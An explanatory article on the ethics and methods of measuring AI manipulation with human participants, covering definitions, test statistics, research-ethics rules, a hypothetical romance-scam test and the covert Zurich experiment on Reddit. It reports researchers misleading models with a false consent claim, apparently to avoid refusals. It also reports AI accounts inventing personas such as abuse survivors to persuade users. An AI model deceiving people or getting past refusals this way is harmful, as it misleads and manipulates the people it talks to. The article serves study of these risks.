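# Ethical and practical limits on measuring AI manipulation with human participants

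## What a test of manipulation tries to measure

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to text. Some of this text changes people's minds, and the models' developers run experiments to find out how much. A manipulation test is an experiment that tries to measure the harmful part of that influence, which bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. Usually, a model converses with volunteers and argues for a position chosen by the experimenters. The experimenters then compare the volunteers' beliefs or actions with those of a similar group who did not talk to the model.

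### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Google DeepMind tests its AI models using definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which drew them from philosophy and psychology. The paper defines persuasion as an attempt to shape a belief or an action that the target can, at least in theory, resist. This distinguishes it from coercion, which uses threats or irresistible incentives, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

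Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which the target can inspect and reject. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the target's decision-making. Deception is the form of manipulation that creates false beliefs, but manipulation does not require deception. For example, someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a loan may say nothing untrue. Many philosophers also require manipulation to be covert. El-Sayed and colleagues leave that condition out of their working definition, so an open appeal to fear can count as manipulation.

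*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions in experiments. It distinguishes manipulation, which succeeds by avoiding the target's scrutiny, from rational persuasion, which succeeds only if its evidence withstands that scrutiny. On this view, the process of manipulation always does some harm, because it fails to respect the target's capacity to decide. Whether the outcome is also harmful depends on whether the manipulation works and whether the resulting change goes against the target's interests. Rational persuasion can also lead to harm, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of someone who, on good evidence, serves a child a nutritious meal without knowing of the child's allergy.

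The distinction is easier to define than to apply to a conversation. In another of their examples, a fitness coach may cite solid health research and also shame the client's body. If the client then takes up running, no one can tell from a record of the running whether the research or the shaming caused it.

Researchers measure efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how much a model's attempts change people's beliefs or behaviour, compared with a control group. Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because it includes any change of mind, whether or not manipulation caused it. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false promises, under given instructions, as counted from transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues also found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so counting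 tactics, though easier, cannot replace measuring efficacy.

Ability is what a model can achieve when it tries to manipulate, and willingness is whether it tries when asked. Willingness here describes the model's output and implies nothing about inner wants. It differs from propensity, which is whether the model manipulates without being asked. A model may use no manipulative tactics under a neutral prompt but produce them at once on request. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine automated tests and concludes that most published scores mix ability with willingness.

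### The five parts of a test

Every test fixes a model, its instructions, a target, the length and stakes of the contact, and an outcome to measure.

Models tested under the same product name can differ. A company can test the version it sells, which is trained to refuse harmful requests, or a helpful-only version, which follows instructions but lacks that training. It can also give the model more computing time per answer, or tools such as web search. The model's instructions are usually in a system prompt, a text that it receives before the conversation starts and that the target does not see. The prompt names the position to argue for. It may also list manipulative tactics, forbid lying, or let the model choose its methods. Because the experimenter supplies the aim, a test does not have to determine whether the model has intentions of its own.

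The target may be a person, often a paid volunteer from an online recruitment platform, or a simulated target, meaning another language model that plays the person. Some automated tests have no target, and a scoring program rates how persuasive a text looks. Tests also vary widely in how much contact the model has with the target and what outcome they measure. In one of the tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, the model has five rounds of messages to talk a simulated person into eating less meat, and the score is the change in that person's stated intention. In another, the model plays a con artist with up to ten rounds to get a donation, and the score is the amount donated in dollars. Neither simulated person has anything to lose. When the targets are people, the outcome can be an opinion on a scale, a signature on a petition or a payment out of their own bonus.

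These choices affect even how models rank. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran all nine tests on the same fifteen models, using the same simulated target and judge wherever a test needed either. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on a third. Across the eight tests with reliable scores, the average rank correlation was 0.25 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation), so a model's score in one setting is a poor guide to its persuasiveness in another.

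### How an effect becomes a number

In an invented experiment, two hundred people rate their support for banning cars from a city centre from 0 to 100. Half of them, picked at random, then talk to a model that argues for the ban. The other half, the control group, read a neutral leaflet. Both groups average 40 at the start. Afterwards, the group that talked to the model averages 52 and the control group averages 44.

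The change from before to after is 12 points with the model and 4 points without it. People's answers also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as having thought about the question or guessing what the researchers hope for. Subtracting those 4 points leaves an effect of 8 points. To compare this with a study that used a seven-point scale, researchers often divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 20, the effect is 8 / 20 = 0.4 standard deviations. The same 8-point effect looks bigger in a group whose members agreed more to begin with, because the standard deviation is smaller.

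Behaviour is often a matter of yes or no. Suppose 30 of the 100 people who talked to the model sign a petition for the ban, against 20 of the 100 in the control group. The difference is 10 percentage points. An odds ratio expresses the same result differently. The odds of an event are the number of people who did it divided by the number who did not:

- with the model: 30 / 70 = 0.43
- without it: 20 / 80 = 0.25
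- odds ratio: 0.43 / 0.25 = 1.7

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. Here, an odds ratio of 1.7 means that 1.5 times as many people signed, not 1.7 times as many. The practical importance of an odds ratio depends on how common the act was to start with. If only 2 per cent of the control group had signed, the same ratio would mean an increase of about 1.4 percentage points instead of 10.

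The result also depends on what the control group sees. In the human study behind Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the control group read cards with common arguments for or against a position. An odds ratio of 1 in such a design would show only that conversation worked no better than the cards, and both might have changed people's views substantially.

Refusals also make the average effect harder to interpret. If the model in the car experiment refused to argue in half of its conversations, and those fifty people moved no more than the control group, an average effect of 8 points would mean 16 points where the model argued and zero where it refused. Counting refusals as zero measures the model's effect on users in practice, while leaving them out comes closer to measuring what it can do. But if the model refuses some people more than others, leaving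 refusals out undoes the random assignment that made the groups comparable.

### What it takes to show that a model cannot

An inability argument holds that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks, contains such an argument, though not under that name. If a model falls short of every capability threshold on the company's list, the company treats its risk as acceptable because the model should not have the capabilities that the harm requires. The main alternative is to argue that safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or monitoring accounts, prevent the harm. But users find ways around safeguards, and anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to remove the safeguards. Bypassing or removing safeguards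 does not give a model an ability it lacks, although further training might.

Regulators and developers both want to know whether such an argument holds for manipulation. Providers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The part for the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The others are loss of control, cyber offence, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The manipulation risk covers "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in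 high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. The company still labels the level exploratory. The AI company xAI also assesses harmful manipulation, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

To show that a model's capacity for manipulation stays below the point where the harm becomes severe, evaluators need an upper bound on what it could achieve with the instructions, targets and length of contact that a determined misuser would choose. Ordinary studies instead estimate the average effect of one set-up on one sample of people.

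Part of the gap is statistical. In the petition example, the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points. The researchers could truthfully report no significant effect without having ruled out one of 20 points. With a thousand people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 14. But adding volunteers only makes the estimate of the same average more precise. It cannot show what the model would do with a better prompt, with a month of conversation instead of ten minutes, or with a target in distress. The average can also hide a susceptible minority, since the effect would be 8 points if one person in five moved by 40 and the rest did not move.

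The EU chapter addresses part of this problem in its discussion of elicitation, which means using prompting, training and tools to bring out a model's full ability. It says companies should elicit as much from a model as relevant misusers could, and that refusals can make capability estimates artificially low. Both points concern how a company handles the model, and better elicitation does not change the limits on what experimenters may do to people.

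An experiment would come closest to an upper bound on a model's ability to manipulate if it let the model use any tactic, for months if necessary, on people with something serious to lose. Researchers cannot ethically run that experiment. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, and they measure low-level, ostensible harms instead. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says Google DeepMind is still exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence.

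The model may also not try to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without being jailbroken. An efficacy study on those subjects would probably show almost no effect for the GPT and Claude models, however persuasive they might be if they tried.

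## What research ethics allows when the treatment is manipulation

Research ethics has no general rule against manipulating people, but it limits how much harm a study may risk and how much of that risk researchers may hide. For decades, psychologists have misled volunteers about the purpose of experiments, often with the approval of ethics committees. Both limits make AI manipulation hard to test. A test of serious manipulation needs participants with something important to lose, and people who know that the model is supposed to manipulate them may be harder to manipulate.

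### The principles of the Belmont Report

American research rules rest on the Belmont Report, written by a national commission. Its history includes the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed the course of syphilis in poor Black men and left them untreated long after an effective treatment became generally available. The report names the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*).

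Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less capable of it. Researchers violate this principle if, without a compelling reason, they withhold information that someone needs for a considered judgement. Researchers can respect volunteers' judgement even when testing a dangerous drug, but manipulation is awkward to test because the treatment itself is meant to bypass the judgement that the principle protects.

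Beneficence requires researchers to do no harm, and to maximise benefits and minimise harms. The commission recognised that these duties can conflict, since finding out what is harmful may require exposing someone to it. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. Researchers should not choose people because they are easy to reach or manipulate, unless that is relevant to the problem under study.

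The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold some information from participants if the study truly requires it, the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers hid and correcting any false beliefs the study created. Researchers may never conceal a risk to get people to cooperate, and they must answer direct questions about the research truthfully.

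### What the Common Rule requires

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) turns these principles into binding rules. Its main part, the Common Rule, requires most studies on people to get approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the American name for an ethics committee. An IRB has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflict of interest.

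Before approving a study, the IRB must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable, given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It must also find that the researchers will select participants fairly and obtain their informed consent. These requirements set no maximum risk, so adults can, for example, agree to join a trial of a toxic cancer drug.

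Informed consent normally requires researchers to explain the study's purpose, its procedures and its foreseeable risks. An IRB may waive consent, or let researchers leave some of this out, only if all of these conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or omission.
- If the study uses information that identifies people, it could not practicably do without it.
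- The waiver or omission will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- Participants will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life, or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Important knowledge can justify a serious risk if participants know everything that consent requires, but if researchers hide part of it, the risk must be minimal, however important the knowledge. This requirement causes most of the difficulty in testing manipulation.

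The Common Rule exempts some studies from most of these requirements. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to them in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. The researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Examples in the rule include playing an online game and deciding how to share a small sum of money with someone else. Further conditions protect participants' privacy.

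A study that deceives participants can qualify for this exemption only if they authorise the deception beforehand. Researchers must tell them that they will be unaware of or misled about the study's nature or purposes, and participants must agree to take part anyway. The researchers need not reveal what the deception is.

A short political chat with a model poses few problems under these rules. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants, many of whom talked to a chatbot that argued about immigration or the minimum wage. Yale University's committee deemed the research exempt.

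Children and prisoners have extra protection in research that HHS conducts or supports. The exemption for benign interventions does not apply to children. A parent must generally give permission, and children who are old enough must also agree. When a study poses more than minimal risk to children and offers them no direct benefit, an IRB can approve it only if the risk is a minor increase over minimal, the experience resembles what the children already go through, and the study is likely to yield vital knowledge about a disorder or condition they have. Otherwise, the study needs approval from the Secretary of HHS, who must consult experts and the public. These rules leave researchers little room to test directly whether companion chatbots manipulate teenagers.

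The exemption covers prisoners only when a study of a broader population incidentally includes them. Other studies of prisoners must concern incarceration and crime, prisons as institutions, conditions that particularly affect prisoners, or practices likely to improve the participants' own health or well-being. A general test of a model's ability to manipulate would fit none of these categories. The IRB must include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative, and it must check that the rewards for taking part are not so attractive, by prison standards, that they impair prisoners' ability to weigh the risks.

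The Common Rule requires additional safeguards for anyone likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. Its list of such groups is open-ended, so an IRB can include lonely, grieving or ill adults even though the regulations have no separate section for them.

The rules may be looser in one respect than this field needs. Under them, IRBs should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as risks of the research. If a study discovers an unusually effective way to manipulate people, the chance that swindlers will copy it does not count against approval.

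### Professional codes in the United States and Britain

The American Psychological Association's (APA) professional rules forbid members to deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, whatever its scientific benefit. In milder studies, members may use deception only if the study's significant scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and there is no feasible way to do the study without deception.

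APA members must explain any deception to participants as early as feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. Participants may then withdraw their data. Members must also take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know of and to minimise any harm they learn their procedures have caused. These rules may change because the APA is revising its code. Its *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme of convention sessions for August 2026, included a discussion of the current draft.

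The British equivalent is the British Psychological Society's *BPS Code of Human Research Ethics* (2021), which sets out general principles for all research with human participants. British universities draw on it in their own procedures. The University of Oxford's *Research Involving the Deception of Adult Participants* (2021) counts both giving false information and withholding information about a study's aims or process as deception. It quotes the society's requirement that research involving deception have strong scientific merit.

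The University of St Andrews quotes a stricter condition from the same code, under which deception is inappropriate if participants are likely to respond with discomfort, anger or objections when they find out. A committee could therefore refuse a study over much milder reactions than the APA's "severe emotional distress". Read literally, the condition would exclude many realistic tests of manipulation, because most people dislike learning that a machine has fooled them. A committee can read it less literally and ask whether participants would object once they understood the reasons for the deception.

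### Who has to follow the rules

The Common Rule covers research that participating federal departments conduct, support or otherwise regulate, including research abroad. It usually doesn't cover tests that a company pays for on its own model. Universities often review privately funded studies too. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for Chen and colleagues' study, and Yale's committee still reviewed it.

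AI companies mostly rely on internal committees. At Google DeepMind, the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC) supervised the nine studies of harmful manipulation by Akbulut and colleagues, which had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Akbulut and colleagues describe HuBREC as an internal review board chaired by independent academics. Outside chairs make it harder for a company to approve its own projects without proper scrutiny. But for research outside the Common Rule, no federal regulation requires a company to have such a committee or sets its membership.

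Many journals also ask authors to name the committee that approved a study on people, but this check matters only to companies that want to publish in them. Professional associations' codes still bind members who work at a company, but many of the people who test AI models are engineers and computer scientists, not psychologists.

### A two-month romance as a test case

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could carry out a romance scam. It plans to recruit 400 adults who score high on a loneliness questionnaire, and its consent form describes a study of online friendship. Each participant chats with the model, which poses as a person. The model builds a romance over two months with a randomly chosen half of the participants and only makes small talk with the rest. The model then tells everyone that it has a medical emergency and asks for $500. The company will compare how many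 people pay in each group.

This test does not qualify for the exemption for benign interventions, because two months is too long to count as brief and losing $500 is harmful. The company also has good reason to think that participants will be embarrassed to learn that they fell in love with a program. Even if participants authorised deception in advance, the intervention would still not be benign, so the exemption would not apply.

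Minimal risk depends on probability as well as magnitude, so it would not be enough if the company argued that romance scams are part of daily life. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 100 lonely adults meets a romance scammer in any two months, and a tenth of those lose money. Of the 200 people in the romance group, 2 would have met a scammer anyway, with an expected 0.2 victims. The study would expose all 200 and raise the expected number of victims to 20, a hundredfold increase.

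Since the risk is more than minimal, the IRB cannot let the company leave the romance and the request for money out of the consent form. The plan would meet some of the other conditions for altering consent, because the researchers could hardly run this test on people who knew the plan, and they could explain everything afterwards. But it would fail another, because taking someone's savings under false pretences clearly affects their rights and welfare. The company could not solve the problem by saying in the form that it will reveal some features of the study later, because it would still be hiding a serious risk.

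Participants must also be free to leave at any time, and formally they would be, but the model's task is to make them want to stay. The Belmont Report's examples of undue influence include manipulating a person's choice through the controlling influence of a close relative. A model posing as a romantic partner would gain similar influence and could use it to keep people in the study. Many participants would also ask whether their partner was real. If the duty to answer direct questions about the research truthfully extends to the researchers' chatbot, the chatbot would have to admit that it is an AI, which would end the test.

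The choice of lonely people is easier to defend. Romance scams may work differently on them, so the company would have a reason other than convenience for choosing them. An IRB could accept that reason but would expect additional safeguards, and this plan has none.

Debriefing usually repairs the effects of deception, but in this test it would cause much of the harm, because participants would learn that someone they loved did not exist. If the researchers can reasonably expect that discovery to cause severe distress, the APA's code forbids the study. The British condition about discomfort, anger or objections would rule it out even more easily.

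To get approval, the company would have to change most of the plan:

| Part of the test | As proposed | What a committee might approve |
|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | Seems to be a person | Participants know that it is an AI model |
| Consent | Describes a study of online friendship | Participants agree to talk to a model that may try to influence and mislead them |
| Relationship | Romance | Friendly conversation |
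| Length | Two months | One or a few short sessions |
| Money | $500 of the participant's own | A small bonus from the study, which the researchers restore afterwards |
| Participants | Adults who score high on loneliness | Adults in general, except those who show signs of distress |
| Monitoring | None | Staff read the chats and stop any that upset people |
| Debriefing | After two months | Straight after the last session, with a check that people understood it |

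*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a study much closer to the right-hand column. The researchers had 1,035 adults ask an AI model for everyday advice, and one of the available topics was feeling lonely. In some groups, the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. The conversations lasted five to ten exchanges. The researchers measured how much participants' ratings of a belief changed, and they fully debriefed everyone. To check that participants understand the debriefing, the company could copy Akbulut and colleagues, who required participants to take a quiz on it.

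The company could avoid some of these changes, keeping the lonely participants and running the study for several weeks, if it told them that their partner is a model that will try to win their affection and then ask them for money. The study would no longer hide a serious risk, so the IRB could weigh that risk against the value of the knowledge. If the company kept the secrecy instead, it would have to make the stakes trivial. Neither version would show whether the model could get $500 from a lonely person who believed the romance was real.

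### Are the rules too strict?

One argument for looser rules is that the public is exposed anyway. A company can have a companion chatbot talk to millions of lonely adults for months without asking an ethics committee. Researchers who want to set up the same conversations to learn whether they do harm may need approval, because the Common Rule applies to activities designed to produce generalizable knowledge, whether or not they are riskier than ordinary business. Shen and colleagues cite a figure of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If models can manipulate people, forbidding the experiment does not protect those users, and it leaves everyone knowing less about the danger.

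The Belmont Report acknowledges that refusing research can mean losing substantial benefits. If a committee rejects the romance test to protect volunteers, some users will go without a warning that would have saved them, and nobody can identify those users. The company could also repair some of the harm to volunteers. If 20 people each sent $500, refunding them all would cost $10,000, far less than a large fraud could take from the public.

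The main reply is that researchers may not harm some people in order to inform others. The Belmont Report cites the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others. The commission that wrote the report was less strict, accepting that other people's interests can sometimes justify the risks by themselves if the subjects' rights are protected. Unlike volunteers in a dangerous vaccine trial, participants in the romance test would not know what they had agreed to. The fact that a real scammer might have found them does not amount to consent, just as living in a city with many burglars does not give researchers permission to break in. The company could refund the participants' money, but it could not undo two months of attachment.

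Deception can also erode trust in research. People who have been tricked in one study may doubt the instructions in the next, or refuse to take part. This would especially hurt research on manipulation, since suspicious participants are likely to resist a model they would otherwise have believed. People who never volunteered can lose trust too if researchers skip consent, as they did in an experiment on Reddit users who did not know they were arguing with AI.

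The argument from exposure is weaker than it looks, because it supports more oversight of products at least as well as it supports less oversight of research. It is also a better justification for studying existing exposure than for adding to it. Researchers can ask people who already have AI companions for permission to analyse their conversations, without asking participants to start new romantic relationships with an AI.

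The complaint that ethics committees are too cautious has more force in borderline cases. Suppose participants know they are talking to a model that may mislead them, the study lasts three weeks, and they can lose only a bonus that the researchers will later restore. Two committees could reasonably disagree about whether the study is riskier than daily life. A cautious committee has little reason to approve it, since it would share the blame if someone got hurt but would face no consequences for refusing.

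The head of a federal department may waive some or all of the Common Rule's conditions for particular research, normally after giving public notice and a justification. Any procedures used instead must be consistent with the principles of the Belmont Report. A waiver could allow the three-week study, but the romance test would probably still be prohibited, because hiding a serious risk from the people who bear it violates those principles.

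## The Reddit experiment run without consent

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Nobody who argued with the accounts had agreed to take part in a study.

People on r/ChangeMyView post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. If a reply shifts the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta", so the forum keeps its own record of successful persuasion. Its rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

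### What the ethics committee reviewed

Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that the experiment was one of four studies in a project on reducing polarisation. The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the experiment "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The university told 404 Media about this advice and said that such recommendations are not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). An American IRB, by contrast, can stop a study that falls under the Common Rule. The researchers wrote in their anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), that the committee had approved the study.

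The researchers told participants nothing while the experiment ran, and later admitted breaking the forum's rule on AI. According to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a Pursuit article by University of Melbourne academics, the committee had approved arguments based on values, but the team then tailored replies to individual users without seeking approval for the change.

### How the accounts worked

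The draft describes a largely automatic process:

1. A model discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the team used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had won deltas.
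3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies. For the generic and personalised conditions, the team used a mixture of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.
4. Another model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament.
5. The winning reply went up on the forum after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The researchers also misled the models. The prompt for guessing personal details, which 404 Media published, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers may have added this to prevent refusals. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes another planned prompt, which prohibited lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to "make up a persona" and describe its past experiences. Because a model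 has no such past, this prompt allowed it to lie about who was speaking.

One of the experiment's accounts wrote as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, and described the woman who had targeted him. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* documented another that argued "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators also found an account posing as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse. The researchers said they had read every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content, so these comments evidently passed their review.

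### The reported results

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts during the period the draft covers. The researchers excluded posts that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478. They calculated the share of AI comments that had earned a delta and compared it with the share for human comments that replied directly to a post.

| Comments | Earned a delta | 95 per cent confidence interval | Percentile among regular commenters | Percentile among experts |
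|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The percentiles rank each AI condition against individual people. Regular commenters had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and experts had also won at least 30 deltas before that year. The generic AI comments had a higher success rate than 98.7 per cent of regular commenters.

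The results with and without personalisation were almost the same. The comparison between AI and humans is less reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions but not to human or AI commenters. People choose which posts to answer, and many reply hastily, while each AI comment was selected from 16 candidates.

Leaving out more than half of the posts could also have distorted the results, but probably not enough to erase the difference. If the three groups were about equal in size, the rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. Even if none of the excluded posts had produced a delta, the overall rate would have been about 7 per cent, more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, which suggests that some of the excluded posts did produce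 deltas.

Users award deltas publicly, on a forum where people come to have their views challenged. A delta does not show how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted. The Melbourne academics also object that the researchers did not control for bots and trolls, so some posters may have been insincere or automated.

According to the draft, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments. However, Ho reported that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their comments without telling the account holders.

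### The complaint and the withdrawal

The researchers informed the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, then told the forum's members on 26 April. They argued that researchers had already studied manipulation by language models extensively without experimenting on people who had not consented, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

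The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but defended the experiment. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views. But those people had not asked for invented personal stories, and a poster who trusted a supposed rape survivor's account had no way to find out that it was fiction.

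The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first declined to block publication. It told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project yielded important insights and its risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, considered the users' reactions evidence of harm and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst says that participants provide a service and must hear about the risks even when these are low.

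Two days after the moderators' post, Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment wrong "on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. The university then said that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

### What the accounts wrote

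Reddit let the moderators release the AI comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. Another language model labelled each comment, and people checked samples of the labels. The labels cover references to identity; ways of agreeing, disagreeing and claiming authority; and eight errors of reasoning that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described.

The account claimed an identity of its own, such as an ethnicity, a profession or a history of trauma, in 657 comments (42.9 per cent). Almost all of these claims must have been false. The AI referred to the poster's identity, such as their political affiliation or age, in 707 comments (46.1 per cent). Three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 64.7 per cent appealed to personal experience. Disagreement appeared in 93.3 per cent and agreement or concession in 72.6 per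 cent, so most comments contained both.

The most frequent reasoning error, found in 43.8 per cent of comments, was the availability heuristic, which here means using a vivid case as evidence of how common something is. Arguments that judged likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype appeared in 40.5 per cent. The researchers coded confirmation bias in the 24.4 per cent of comments that dismissed or suppressed contrary evidence. Two people agreed with about 95 per cent of the labels for these errors in a sample of 400 comments, but Jaidka and Ahmed had used the same sample to improve the labelling instructions, so the labels may be less accurate on other comments.

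Human debaters also tell vivid stories and cite research. Jaidka and Ahmed found more claims of authority and more disagreement in the AI comments than earlier studies had found in human comments on the forum, but they did not compare AI and human comments from the same discussions. They counted how often the AI comments used each tactic (propensity), not whether it worked (efficacy). The released data do not identify the model or condition behind each comment, and the analysis does not relate tactics to deltas, so it cannot show whether the invented abuse survivor persuaded anyone whom an honest argument would not have.

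### The 78th and the 98th percentile

GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile of human writers in OpenAI's own test with material from r/ChangeMyView, but the 98th in the covert experiment. Linch (2026) cites this difference in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, as evidence that experiments often fail to bring out a model's full persuasive ability.

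The first number, 78.1, comes from OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, a safety report on new models that also gives results for GPT-4o. The second matches the generic condition's 98.7, but that condition used models from three companies, including GPT-4o. Only the community-aligned condition used GPT-4o alone, and it reached 88.9 after extra training. When OpenAI repeated its test with a newer GPT-4o for its second *o1 system card* (2024), that model and three others scored between about 80 and 90. Comparing more closely matched models removes most of the 20-point gap.

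The two percentiles also measure different things. OpenAI's is the probability that evaluators rate a random AI reply above a random human one. The Zurich figure ranks the AI's average success rate against the averages of individual people. Applying OpenAI's method to the generic condition's deltas shows how much this matters. In a random pair of one AI and one human comment:

- only the AI comment earns a delta: 0.168 × 0.973 = 0.163
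- only the human comment earns one: 0.027 × 0.832 = 0.022
- the result is a tie, almost always because neither earns one: 0.814

If each side gets half of the ties, the AI scores 0.163 + 0.407 = 0.57, which would put it at the 57th percentile. Deltas are so rare that most pairs end in a tie, whereas a five-point rating scale separates more pairs. The score therefore does not mean that the covert AI was less persuasive than the one in OpenAI's test.

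OpenAI's evaluators scored arguments about other people's opinions from 1 to 5, while Reddit posters judged arguments about their own opinions. An evaluator might give a high score to a well-written argument that would not have persuaded the poster. A poster might also be moved by a story from someone who had suffered the same thing, even if an evaluator following a scoring guide would give it little credit. The change of judge could therefore raise or lower the result.

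OpenAI's models probably faced stronger human competition, because the company compared them with replies it had selected as persuasive, while the Zurich team compared its AI with regular commenters of any skill. Against the experts, the generic condition fell from 98.7 to 96.5 and the community-aligned one from 88.9 to 75.4. The Zurich team also posted only the best of 16 candidate replies, while OpenAI describes no such selection.

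Personalisation explains little of the result, because the generic condition did almost as well. Being allowed to invent a life story could explain more. Willison points out that the experiment may have compared debaters who could fabricate experiences with debaters who mostly told the truth, regardless of whether either was a machine. Nothing in OpenAI's description of its test suggests that its models were also allowed to invent experiences.

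The lack of consent may well have helped the Zurich accounts persuade people, since people who know they are arguing with a persuasive AI can be on their guard. Neither team ran the comparison needed to measure that effect, which would hold the models, arguments, judges and scoring constant and vary only what people knew.

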